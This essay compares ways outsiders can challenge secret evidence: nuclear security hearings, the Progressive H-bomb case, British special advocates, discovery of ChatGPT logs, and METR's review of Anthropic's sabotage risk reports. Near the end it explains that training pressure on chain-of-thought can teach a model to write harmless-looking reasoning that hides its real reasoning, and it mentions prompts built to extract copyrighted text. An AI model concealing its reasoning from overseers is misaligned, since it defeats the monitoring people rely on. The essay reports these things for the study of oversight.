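- It had to change a security procedure for everyone, including its guards. The public version does not reveal the change.
- Before the fuel arrived, it had to show that it could stop a theft, using both planning exercises and mock attacks.
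- It had to monitor one part of the plant continuously until the fuel was in the reactor. The location is also secret.
- It had to finish its procedures for receiving and guarding the fuel, write them down and put them into effect. These covered coordination with the police and a commitment that the armed guards would be dedicated to protecting the plutonium.

The second condition was probably the most valuable, because mock attacks test a defense in a way that an argument between experts cannot. The judges noted that the NRC did not appear to have watched a mock attack at Catawba since 1997.

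The staff had already granted Duke the license change and the exemptions on March 3, a week before the board ruled. The League asked the commissioners to intervene, but the board's decision made the request moot. Duke then complied with all four conditions, and nobody appealed.

### Why the Commission disapproved them

In April the commissioners decided on their own initiative to review the conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), CLI-05-14, issued on June 20, disapproved all four. The League had argued that there was nothing left to decide because Duke had already complied. The commissioners replied that they wanted to avoid implying that they approved of the conditions.

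They gave two main reasons. The first was that the board had overestimated how attractive the fuel would be to terrorists, against the weight of the evidence. The second was that Duke and the staff had shown that the guards could defeat either of the two attacks the League had devised, which was enough to justify the exemptions. The board had therefore not needed to interpret the design basis threat itself, and boards should send such questions to the commissioners in future.

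The League's first brief offered no substantive defense of the conditions. It gave one only in its reply, when Duke and the staff could no longer answer. The commissioners criticized this but considered the reply anyway.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the board or the commissioners judged the evidence better, because both had the same sealed record and the commissioners cited pages the public may not read to support their main factual findings. The ruling makes the League's earlier complaint look stronger, because the commissioners ended up close to the view they had expressed before the hearing. That does not prove they had prejudged the case, since the hearing evidence may have persuaded them. But a public explanation that critics could check would have been more convincing.

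### Catawba, Savannah River and the four tests

Curran and Lyman saw most of what they needed to understand Duke's plans, including the guards' procedures and response times, and could question the people who wrote the plans. They did not get the revised threat description or the classified guidance, so they knew much more about the defense than about the official standard it had to meet.

None of these rulings records a leak by Curran or Lyman, though an unnoticed leak would not appear in a ruling. The League reported that both had complied with all security requirements, but that is its own account. Still, Duke and the staff had repeatedly opposed giving them documents and had good reason to report any breach they knew of.

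Only these two people on the League's side could read the secret material. Without having read it, the League's directors had to decide whether to continue the case and explain the case to the public. In their own report, they could describe the first condition only as a change to security procedures "regarding plutonium fuel". A resident near the plant could learn from the redacted decision that the judges had found weaknesses, but not how serious they were.

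The last test is whether a finding can change the decision. In practice, the League's challenge led to extra precautions for these four assemblies, because Duke met the conditions, including the exercises against theft, before the commissioners disapproved them. But future challengers cannot rely on the board's decision as a precedent, and a company that expects the commissioners to remove similar conditions may be tempted to appeal before complying.

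A later case had an even less visible result. The League and allied groups contested the license for a plant meant to produce MOX fuel in bulk at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Contentions 9 to 11, which the NRC withheld from the public, concerned how the operator would keep track of its plutonium. The licensing board ruled for the operator in 2014, and the commissioners upheld the ruling in 2015, with Commissioner Jeff Baran dissenting.

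At Savannah River, the intervenors again argued about secret material before a board, but they won no conditions. The dissent told the public that someone with access to the sealed evidence disagreed with the outcome, but it had no legal effect. People who could not read the contentions had little basis for deciding whether Baran or his colleagues were right. The government cancelled the unfinished plant in 2018, so nobody tested its accounting system in operation.

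## Who can challenge evidence that is classified?

At Catawba, the League's lawyer and expert could read the company's guard plans, but the commissioners kept two classified documents from them. When a government relies on classified evidence, it often refuses to show the challenger any of it, but someone with a security clearance may examine it on the challenger's behalf. This could be the challenger's own lawyer or expert, a *special advocate* (a cleared lawyer who argues for a party in closed hearings but may not freely discuss the secret evidence with that party), or a committee of scientists who belong to neither side.

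### Cleared lawyers in the hydrogen bomb case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never seen classified documents. He pieced the design together from encyclopedias, interviews and visits to weapons factories, because he thought secrecy kept the public out of debates about nuclear arms. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article for accuracy, and the department replied that much of it was secret. The government sued on March 8, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication the next day.

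Officials filed sworn statements that explained the weapon more accurately than Morland had. The defense needed clearances to read them. The government issued 45 to defense lawyers, their staff and expert witnesses, and 23 to court personnel, including four judges, according to *The Holocaust Bomb* (Morland, 1999). Seven defense experts already had clearances. Morland and the magazine's two editors refused clearances because they thought a clearance would amount to a permanent gag order.

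The defendants agreed not to ask their lawyers too closely about the closed hearings. Morland therefore learned only after the case that he had made a technical mistake and that his own lawyers had used it to defend him. They argued that his article could not reveal one of the three concepts at issue because it described that concept wrongly. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, swore in support that no American weapon he knew of worked the way Morland described. The lawyers' argument was sensible, but Morland was embarrassed to read it because he had wanted to show that ordinary people could understand the weapon.

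The court's order also restricted what the defendants could say in public. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told the public radio network MPR (1979) that he could not even confirm or deny what others had published.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Warren had to choose between eminent experts who disagreed. He declined to appoint his own panel because he thought it would only add more opinions. He offered the two sides five cleared mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, but the sides did not agree to use them. On March 26 he extended the ban on publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. When a judge weighs the risks like this, a side whose cleared experts merely raise doubts about the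 government's evidence is likely to lose.

### How public sources undid the government's case

Some of the defense's best evidence was already public. The physicist Theodore Postol filed statements showing that concepts the government considered secret had appeared in print. The defense also pointed to two weapons reports that the government had declassified by mistake and left on open shelves in the Los Alamos library. The government accepted that one of them revealed all three concepts. In June the federal district court in Wisconsin still refused to lift the ban. Judge Warren ruled that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

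The case collapsed in September, after the cleared lawyers had kept it going for six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a design-your-own-bomb contest as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a newspaper in Madison published it anyway, which led the government to drop its lawsuit. The magazine printed Morland's article in November.

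*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), written by four scientists who helped the defense, argues that the lawsuit itself gave away information. When officials swore in public that Morland's account was essentially correct, they confirmed something outsiders could not have known. A holder that fights to protect a secret may therefore reveal which guesses about it are right.

Their book also shows that a stand-in who has read a secret can come under suspicion when it appears elsewhere, even if somebody else worked it out independently. After the case, the Justice Department investigated whether government scientists had leaked secret court papers that helped people such as Hansen. The four believed they were among the suspects. The two with the appropriate clearances compared Hansen's letter with the secret papers and could not find the alleged similarities, though they were hardly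 neutral judges. A year later, the department announced that it would prosecute nobody.

### Substitutes for secrets in criminal trials

A defendant in a criminal trial may have more bargaining power, because prosecutors sometimes drop charges to keep secrets out of open court. Lawyers call a defendant's threat to reveal such secrets "graymail". Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets a judge give the jury a substitute for the secret.

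When prosecutors hand over evidence, they may ask the judge to let them delete classified details, provide a summary, or admit the facts that a document would tend to prove. The judge can consider this request without showing it to the defense. A defendant who expects to reveal classified information at trial must give written notice, and the judge then decides whether the information is relevant and admissible. If it is, prosecutors may again propose a substitute, which the judge must accept if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". For example, the jury might hear about "Person 1" instead of a named informant.

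If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge must keep the secret out of the trial. But the judge then normally dismisses the charges, or chooses a lesser remedy such as dropping one charge or striking a witness's testimony. In 2011, as prosecutors prepared to try Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, for keeping classified documents, the judge found some of their substitutes inadequate. They withdrew evidence to avoid disclosing more, and Drake pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanor.

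The Act puts some of the burden of secrecy on the government, which *The Progressive*'s defendants could not do. But it covers only criminal cases. Judges also usually require defense lawyers to obtain clearances, and often forbid them to share classified evidence with their clients. When judges approve deletions without hearing from the defense, they have to guess what an opposing expert might have found useful.

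### Britain's special advocates

Britain has gone further in separating the person who sees the evidence from the person whose case depends on it. In civil cases, the government used to rely mainly on *public interest immunity*, which Tomkins describes in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*. If a judge accepted a claim of immunity, neither side could use the evidence. Ministers complained that they had to settle lawsuits against the intelligence agencies because they could not present their defense. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hold closed hearings in ordinary damages cases unless Parliament allowed them. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

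Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, explains the procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). A judge must first declare that the case may include closed hearings. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints a special advocate for the excluded party. The government gives the advocate its relevant material, and the advocate argues for moving as much of it as possible into the open part of the case. In closed hearings, the advocate may cross-examine witnesses and call evidence.

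After receiving the secret material, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the client or the client's ordinary lawyers. The government sees each proposed message and may object. When a case has two advocates, one may delay reading the material to keep talking to the client.

Suppose an informant says a man attended a meeting in Birmingham on a day when he was in hospital. The man could disprove the claim immediately if his advocate asked where he had been that day, but the question might reveal the informant's identity. The advocate can ask the judge to allow a safer question, or hope that the man mentioned the hospital before the advocate received the secret evidence.

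Ouseley reports that British judges have considered giving the client's own lawyers security clearance, as in *The Progressive*, and rejected it under the 2013 Act. The lawyers still could not ask the client to answer the secret evidence, and they might reveal something by accident, even by falling silent at the wrong moment. These objections are serious, but a lawyer who knows the whole case might notice connections that a newly appointed advocate would miss.

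### How much must the client know?

A *gist* is a summary of secret evidence for someone who may not see the original. In *A v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of men Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The court accepted that a special advocate could partly make up for secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. One man knew that the case against him involved large sums passing through his bank account. But the evidence supposedly linking the money to terrorism was secret, so he could not answer it, and the court found the procedure unfair.

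Later that year, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule in *Secretary of State v. AF*, a case about control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on suspected terrorists. The judges held that the suspect must receive enough information to instruct the advocate effectively, even if national security suffers. If the government withholds that information, it cannot rely on the evidence and may have to give up the case. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he felt bound by the European court. He thought its ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system.

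This protection is weaker for someone challenging the government's conduct than for someone whose freedom the government has restricted. According to the Ministry of Justice report, courts have commonly held that the *AF* standard does not apply when a claimant brings the case under the 2013 Act. The judge must still consider ordering a summary, but the summary must leave out anything that would damage national security. A campaign group disputing a secret safety study would probably be in this weaker position.

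### The advocates' own complaints

Ouseley reviewed the Act's first five years and concluded that it broadly worked as Parliament intended. One of the best examples in its favor is the Campaign Against Arms Trade's case over weapons sales to Saudi Arabia. The group won in the Court of Appeal, and Ouseley thought it could not have done so without the closed evidence. Under public interest immunity, the court would almost certainly have excluded that evidence.

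But the advocates seldom had technical help. Ouseley listed 52 cases and found only one in which special advocates had called expert witnesses. All but one of the damages claims settled, often just after the closed argument over disclosure. By then the government and the advocates knew how strong the secret evidence was, but the claimant still did not. Ouseley therefore recommended letting the advocates attend settlement talks.

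The advocates also struggled to make their criticisms public. Thirty-three of them, with experience of every case under the Act, wrote a joint submission to the review. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021), they asked on June 8 for permission to publish it and received permission on June 24, six days before the deadline for evidence. They were also concerned about objections to their joining wider public discussion. The same blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) pointed out that the government's own submission was still unpublished in December, when the advocates replied to it.

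Ouseley made 20 recommendations, including better training, more support staff and a searchable database of closed judgments. The government took 18 months to reply. In April 2024, while the reply was still pending, 25 special advocates (most of those practicing in England, Wales and Northern Ireland) said they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) also noted that the advocates' pay scale had not changed since 2001.

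The UK government's reply, *Closed material procedure* (2024), accepted many of the recommendations. Ministers promised the database, more training, an office in Belfast and clearer rules for confidential messages between advocates and clients. They refused to let advocates join settlement talks because they thought such talks took place in insecure settings and rarely concerned the closed evidence.

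They also insisted on a "taint check" before every appointment, to assess whether an advocate's earlier secret cases might lead them to reveal something accidentally when they meet the new client. Experience can therefore become a reason to exclude an advocate, as it can for experts who read source code. Ouseley had accepted such checks but thought they need not be automatic. Angus McCullough, a longstanding special advocate, was disappointed. In *Washed-up* (McCullough, 2024), he wrote that the government seemed to have deliberately avoided consulting the advocates, and that he would not take new appointments until it carried out Ouseley's recommendations.

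### Canada's version

Britain took the idea partly from Canada. According to QEB, a barristers' chambers, the European court noted in the 1990s that Canada seemed to have a more effective way of reviewing secret evidence, and Britain responded in 1997 with a commission that used special advocates. Canada adopted special advocates for immigration cases in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure in which nobody had the job of contesting the secret evidence on the excluded person's behalf.

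Canadian special advocates also need permission to communicate about the case after seeing the secret evidence. But the judge, not a minister, appoints them from an official list and considers the preference of the person whose case it is. In 2014 Canada's Supreme Court upheld the system and told judges to grant permission generously, refusing only if the government shows a real risk of harmful disclosure. The ban remains, but an advocate can more easily get permission to ask a question like the one about the hospital.

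### Two cases from 2026

In November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears complaints about British surveillance, ruled in a case with two levels of secrecy. Apple and several campaign groups were challenging the government's power to issue a *technical capability notice*, which requires a company to be able to help the authorities obtain data. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple one.

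Everyone attended the open hearing. The tribunal then excluded the campaign groups from a private hearing, and the groups and Apple from a closed one. Jason Beer, a lawyer whom the tribunal had instructed, argued in support of whoever was excluded. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that on November 19 the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The claimants had also argued in open court that this was already obvious from public information, so outsiders can't tell how much Beer's arguments in the closed hearing contributed.

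In the United States, the statute governing the Alien Terrorist Removal Court lets a cleared lawyer examine classified evidence for a permanent resident but not share it with them. The court received its first case in 2026, thirty years after Congress created it (Vladeck, 2026, *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case*). *Secret U.S. Court Gets Its First Case and Its First Deportation* (Terrell, 2026), published by a conservative magazine, reported that the government used the court to deport a lawful permanent resident without providing any classified evidence against her. Lee (2026), in *Dangerous Warning Signs from the First-Ever ATRC Case*, considers the court a threat to democratic rights.

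### A scientific committee examines spent fuel

A dispute over technical evidence may need scientists more than lawyers. In 2003 eight authors, including Edwin Lyman, the League's expert at Catawba, published a paper warning that terrorists could drain a pool where a nuclear plant keeps used fuel. The fuel might then overheat, catch fire and release large amounts of radioactivity. The eight wanted plants to move older fuel into dry casks. The NRC, relying partly on secret studies, thought the paper exaggerated the danger.

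Congress asked the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science, to investigate. The academies chose the committee's members, and US law forbids agencies from using the academies' advice if an agency controlled the committee. But the government had to clear the members and provide the evidence. NRC staff declined to give the committee a formal briefing on the attack that plants must be able to defeat, because they thought it had no need to know. The members pieced much of the information together from other briefings, but reported that they could not examine some important questions, partly because the NRC had not provided the information.

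The committee delivered its classified report in July 2004. It concluded that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that a fire could release a lot of radioactive material. The 2003 paper had called for plants to move all their older fuel. The committee instead recommended studying each plant and taking simpler precautions, such as spreading the hottest fuel among cooler fuel and installing water sprays. It also found that secrecy was making the problem harder to fix, because plant operators could not get some of the NRC's results.

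The academies and the NRC then disagreed about how much of the report to make public. The NRC worried that a public version would help terrorists, while the academies thought the NRC was withholding more than security required. In March 2005 the NRC sent Congress an unclassified response, arguing that some of the committee's recommendations lacked a sound technical basis. The academies considered this response misleading, but the public could not yet compare it with the report. Dominion similarly used MITRE to rebut Halderman's findings on Georgia's voting machines while those findings were under seal.

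The public version came out in April 2005, about nine months after the classified one. It kept the substance of the findings and recommendations but left out sensitive details. The NRC did not have to follow the advice. The committee had recommended an independent assessment of security at the pools, for example, and another academy committee was still asking for one in 2016.

### Choosing, consulting and publishing

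| | Cleared defense team in *The Progressive* | British special advocate | National Academies committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the stand-in? | The challenger, but the government grants clearances | The Attorney General, though the client may request someone | The academies, but the government grants clearances |
| Can the stand-in consult outside specialists? | Yes, if they have clearances | Yes, with clearances and the court's control, but this rarely happens | Yes, in open meetings or, with clearances, in closed ones |
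| Can the stand-in publish a disagreement? | Only what the court's order and the censors allow | Only in general terms, after official checks | Yes, in a public report after a security review |

The committee has clear advantages in a scientific dispute, such as one over classified AI tests, because its members can understand the evidence themselves and the public can read their conclusions. A special advocate, even one who is an excellent lawyer, may not notice that a study rests on a poor assumption. The shortage of expert witnesses in British closed hearings is therefore a serious weakness, which the government could reduce by keeping a list of cleared specialists for advocates to call on.

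But a committee represents no client and decides for itself which questions to pursue. It cannot cross-examine the evidence holder's witnesses, and nobody has to act on its report. A cleared defense team or a special advocate can press one person's objection before a judge who must decide. The Classified Information Procedures Act adds a useful penalty, because a government that insists on secrecy can lose its case.

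The spent-fuel dispute suggests that outsiders and cleared stand-ins can divide the work of challenging classified evidence. Lyman and his co-authors developed their objection from public information, and a cleared committee then tested it against evidence that Lyman's group could not see. The committee's public report came more than two years after the paper, and the review happened only because Congress asked for it.

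## What have lawsuits made AI companies show their opponents?

A judge can order discovery when opponents sue a company, so they don't have to wait for Congress to request a review, as the critics of spent-fuel storage did. The main test of this power against an AI developer is a group of copyright cases in New York, where publishers and authors have obtained more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI.

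The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Other publishers and authors brought similar claims. Judge Sidney Stein now presides over 16 combined lawsuits, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence. The plaintiffs wanted to know which of their works OpenAI had used to train its models, and how often ChatGPT repeated their text to users. OpenAI had told the public that this was "a rare bug", but only OpenAI had the logs that could confirm it.

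### Inspecting the training data

In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let the challengers inspect the text it had used to train the models behind ChatGPT. At a hearing that September, it told Wang it had no tools to search this data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled computer system that the publishers' experts could use only in one room in San Francisco, on laptops OpenAI supplied.

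Most of what is known about the sandbox comes from a motion in which the publishers ask the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). By their account, OpenAI interrupted the work nearly a dozen times in the first week, refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance, and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024 its engineers erased all the programs and search results the experts had stored on one machine.

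OpenAI disputes this last account on its page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI also says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to rerun its searches. Even in this version, the experts had to repeat work because OpenAI controlled the only machine they could use. An inspection agreement could prevent this by requiring a backup before anyone changes the machine.

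The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them, and received results about nine months after the September hearing. The inspection eventually produced evidence. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers' experts now contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in dispute.

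### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The logs were harder to search. OpenAI (2025) explained in a court filing that it compresses old conversations before storing them, so it would have to unpack billions of files to find every mention of *The New York Times*. The two sides therefore agreed to study a sample, but they argued for months about its size and who would search it.

| Date | Step |
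|---|---|
| May 2024 | The publishers request logs related to their content |
| May 2025 | They propose a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations |
| July 2025 | They ask the court for 120 million, then accept OpenAI's offer of 20 million but reserve the right to seek more |
| October 2025 | OpenAI offers to search the 20 million and hand over only the relevant ones |
| November 7, 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce all 20 million |
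| December 3, 2025 | OpenAI asks her to reconsider, and she refuses |
| January 5, 2026 | Stein upholds her orders |
| March 9, 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce another 88 million |

OpenAI holds tens of billions of conversations, but a sample of 20 million is still large enough to measure fairly rare behavior. If ChatGPT copies an article in one conversation in a million, a fair sample should contain about 20 examples. The sample would probably miss behavior that occurs once in 100 million conversations, which could matter a great deal in a dispute about a rare but catastrophic failure.

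A sample also has to be representative. The publishers chose the conversations from a list of dates and other basic details. They allege that OpenAI then replaced more than a million of them because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Their expert concluded that the replacements skewed the sample, and the publishers argue that it now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

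In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI opposed the order in public, partly because it covered chats that users had chosen to delete. Deleting old conversations protects users but may also destroy evidence against the company. In February 2026 Wang was still asking "how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

### Why the publishers wanted to search for themselves

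OpenAI's October proposal relied partly on *n-gram matching*, which looks for conversations that share a run of words with an article. For all the other conversations, the publishers would get only the results of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, so they could count how people used ChatGPT without reading those conversations.

The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their claims of copying, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI argued that the rest had no specific relevance, and that the publishers had never explained why its proposal would not work. It called Wang's orders "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court.

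OpenAI's main defense, fair use, weakens this argument, which would be strong if the case were only about whether ChatGPT had copied particular passages. Fair use permits some copying without permission, and whether it applies here depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it competes with the publishers. Wang therefore found that conversations with no copied text were relevant too. She also cited a music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, in which a court had ordered the company to produce a whole sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so that court never had to weigh users' privacy.

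Letting the holder search also raises a practical objection. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that when one side controls the search tools and decides what counts as a match, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete or test a different theory. Microsoft's evidence in the same litigation shows how much the choice of measure can matter. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company turned over 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Of these, 59,545 shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content, but by another measure Microsoft counted only 24 responses. A challenger who received only those 24 could not study the rest.

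On appeal, Stein held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome method. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. OpenAI had relied on an earlier decision that protected people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped. Stein found this case different because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The users did submit their chats voluntarily, but probably few of them expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them.

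### What removing names can miss

Both judges relied on three protections for users: the limited size of the sample, the protective order and *de-identification*, which means removing details that reveal who someone is. OpenAI's software was designed to remove names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or a company's confidential code.

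Such details can still identify a person when combined. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she runs the only bakery in a certain small town, then asks about the bakery's debts and her cancer treatment. Deleting her name would not hide her from anyone who knows the town. OpenAI cited a real example from 2006, when America Online released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two *Times* reporters worked out who one of them was.

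OpenAI also complained of a double standard. Wang had not made the Times hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, which the newspaper had resisted doing partly to protect confidential reporting. The law sometimes gives journalists special protection, which may justify the difference, but an ordinary user's medical questions can be just as sensitive.

Removing too much can also make evidence harder to use. In December 2025 OpenAI produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation, most of them presumably made by the AI tool it had used. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and ordered OpenAI to redo the work with fewer redactions. The new version arrived on January 22, 2026, 20 months after the first request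 and a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made their articles harder to find. The two sides could have avoided much of this by first testing the tool on a few hundred conversations.

An attorneys'-eyes-only rule still lets a newspaper's outside lawyers and experts read users' conversations. OpenAI says it added controls to stop the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the newspapers replied that, in their own assessment, their lawyers and experts had given "zero cause for concern" in two years under the order.

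The users had no lawyer of their own in this dispute. OpenAI argued on their behalf, but it also had its own reasons for keeping the logs from its opponents. A court could appoint an independent lawyer for the users, as a special advocate represents someone excluded from a closed hearing.

### The 88 million conversations

The publishers learned more about OpenAI's evidence by questioning Vincent Monaco, the employee the company chose to testify about its searches for copied text. After his first deposition, in January 2026, they asked the court for two more collections of logs, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. They also wanted the results of Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal study of how its models repeat copyrighted text.

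Wang ordered OpenAI to produce both collections and to negotiate privacy protections with its opponents. She found that OpenAI had not properly prepared Monaco, and that its pattern of objections and his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to an excerpt from the order published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to block copied text. They could show how ChatGPT behaved without that safeguard, which a safety challenger would also want to know.

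In May OpenAI told the publishers that the collection of 78 million had been on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the publishers had spent months fighting for evidence that their experts could already open but did not recognize. Challengers therefore need an index as well as the files, and a witness who can explain what each file is and how the company has used it.

In their motion for sanctions, filed on July 9, the publishers accuse OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and logs, when it had already built tools to do so. They want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying. OpenAI had earlier told the court that Project Giraffe was meant to answer a different question from the publishers', and that the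 78 million conversations came from the same body of data as the sample. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because much of Monaco's testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion.

The motion was still pending in September. If the court grants it, OpenAI could lose part of its defense because of how it handled the evidence, much as prosecutors can lose a charge under the Classified Information Procedures Act.

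### What the experts found

In the sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text, a rate of 0.00012%. According to OpenAI's brief, as reported by PPC Land, the experts for the Times and the Daily News group found a rate of 0.00011%. In the authors' lawsuit, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) puts the rate for books at no more than 0.00007%.

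Opposing experts who study the same data rarely reach such similar results. Access seems to have largely settled how often exact copies appear in this sample. The dispute now seems to be about whether the sample is fair and whether exact copies are the right thing to count. On its face, the result also supports OpenAI's description of copying as rare, so a holder with a sound claim can benefit from letting its opponents check it.

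Logs show what users ordinarily receive, but not everything a model can be made to do. To study that, both sides wrote their own prompts:

- In one of OpenAI's studies, prompts about 710 randomly chosen works produced more than 68,000 responses and no copied passages.
- In another, prompts designed to extract text from 19 works recovered an average of 2.3% of each.
- The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and obtained partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, by OpenAI's account.

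The publishers' experts ran some of these tests on GPT models that are not available to the public, and used settings that the ordinary chatbot does not offer. This form of model inspection does not require the company to hand over the weights, because an expert can send prompts to a model that stays on the company's computers. Wang's and Stein's orders on the sandbox and the logs concern data about the models, not the weights.

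OpenAI could examine its opponents' evidence too. In September 2026 it told the court that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded one of the main studies they cited without disclosing this. The court granted OpenAI's motion, and the plaintiffs then withdrew the study.

### Who else can use the evidence?

The publishers and authors got this evidence because it was relevant to their legal claims. A researcher who suspects that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice could not use the same orders to read the logs. Someone who sued over such advice would have to make a new request, and the existing sample might not suit the question. The copyright cases cover seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so a challenge to one of OpenAI's newer models would need different evidence.

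The protective order also restricts whom experts can tell about what they find. If a publisher's expert found conversations in which ChatGPT had helped someone plan an attack, the expert could not simply send them to a regulator or a journalist, and would probably need the judge's permission, as Halderman did in Georgia.

The public sees even less. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary critical of the order, notes that the publishers filed under seal their reply arguing for access to all 20 million conversations. The publishers now accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of copying at five stages, but the public version of their brief hides the fifth. OpenAI filed its full October brief under seal and released a redacted version, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

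Some evidence does become public when the parties use it in their arguments. In September 2026 the public could read a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, thought the newly unsealed records gave the Times more support for its case. But the parties choose evidence for their briefs that will help them win a copyright case, so a safety problem in the same records could easily stay hidden.

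Both sides have asked Stein to decide central parts of the case without a trial. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that Stein had not ruled by early November 2026. That was about two and a half years after the publishers first asked for the logs. A publisher can still collect damages after such a wait, but the answer would come much too late for someone trying to stop the release of an unsafe model.

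## What do AI developers show outside reviewers, and on whose terms?

A developer that cooperates can show its evidence to an outsider much faster than a court could force it to. On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave a draft safety report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR published its criticisms 29 days later. By then it had read passages that the public cannot see and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. But METR was reviewing the report at Anthropic's invitation. It could not compel an answer, and Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing.

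### The 2025 review

METR's first review of this kind took about ten weeks. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* presents the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its own safety policy.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full and redacted versions of the report. It also shared a critique by one of its own teams, sample data from tests of the models' behavior, and the evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of capability. The team could discuss all this with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

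METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or correct. Some concerned the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If training rewards or penalizes what a model writes there, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who had only the draft could not have prompted that correction.

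METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees knew. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, but METR managed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models, and it could not publish the checklist answers. The review therefore depended heavily on Anthropic answering in good faith. In a lawsuit, lawyers could have put METR's questions to employees under oath.

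By the end, METR had reduced its list of objections from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor, mostly because Anthropic had changed the report or supplied more information. METR agreed that the risk was low.

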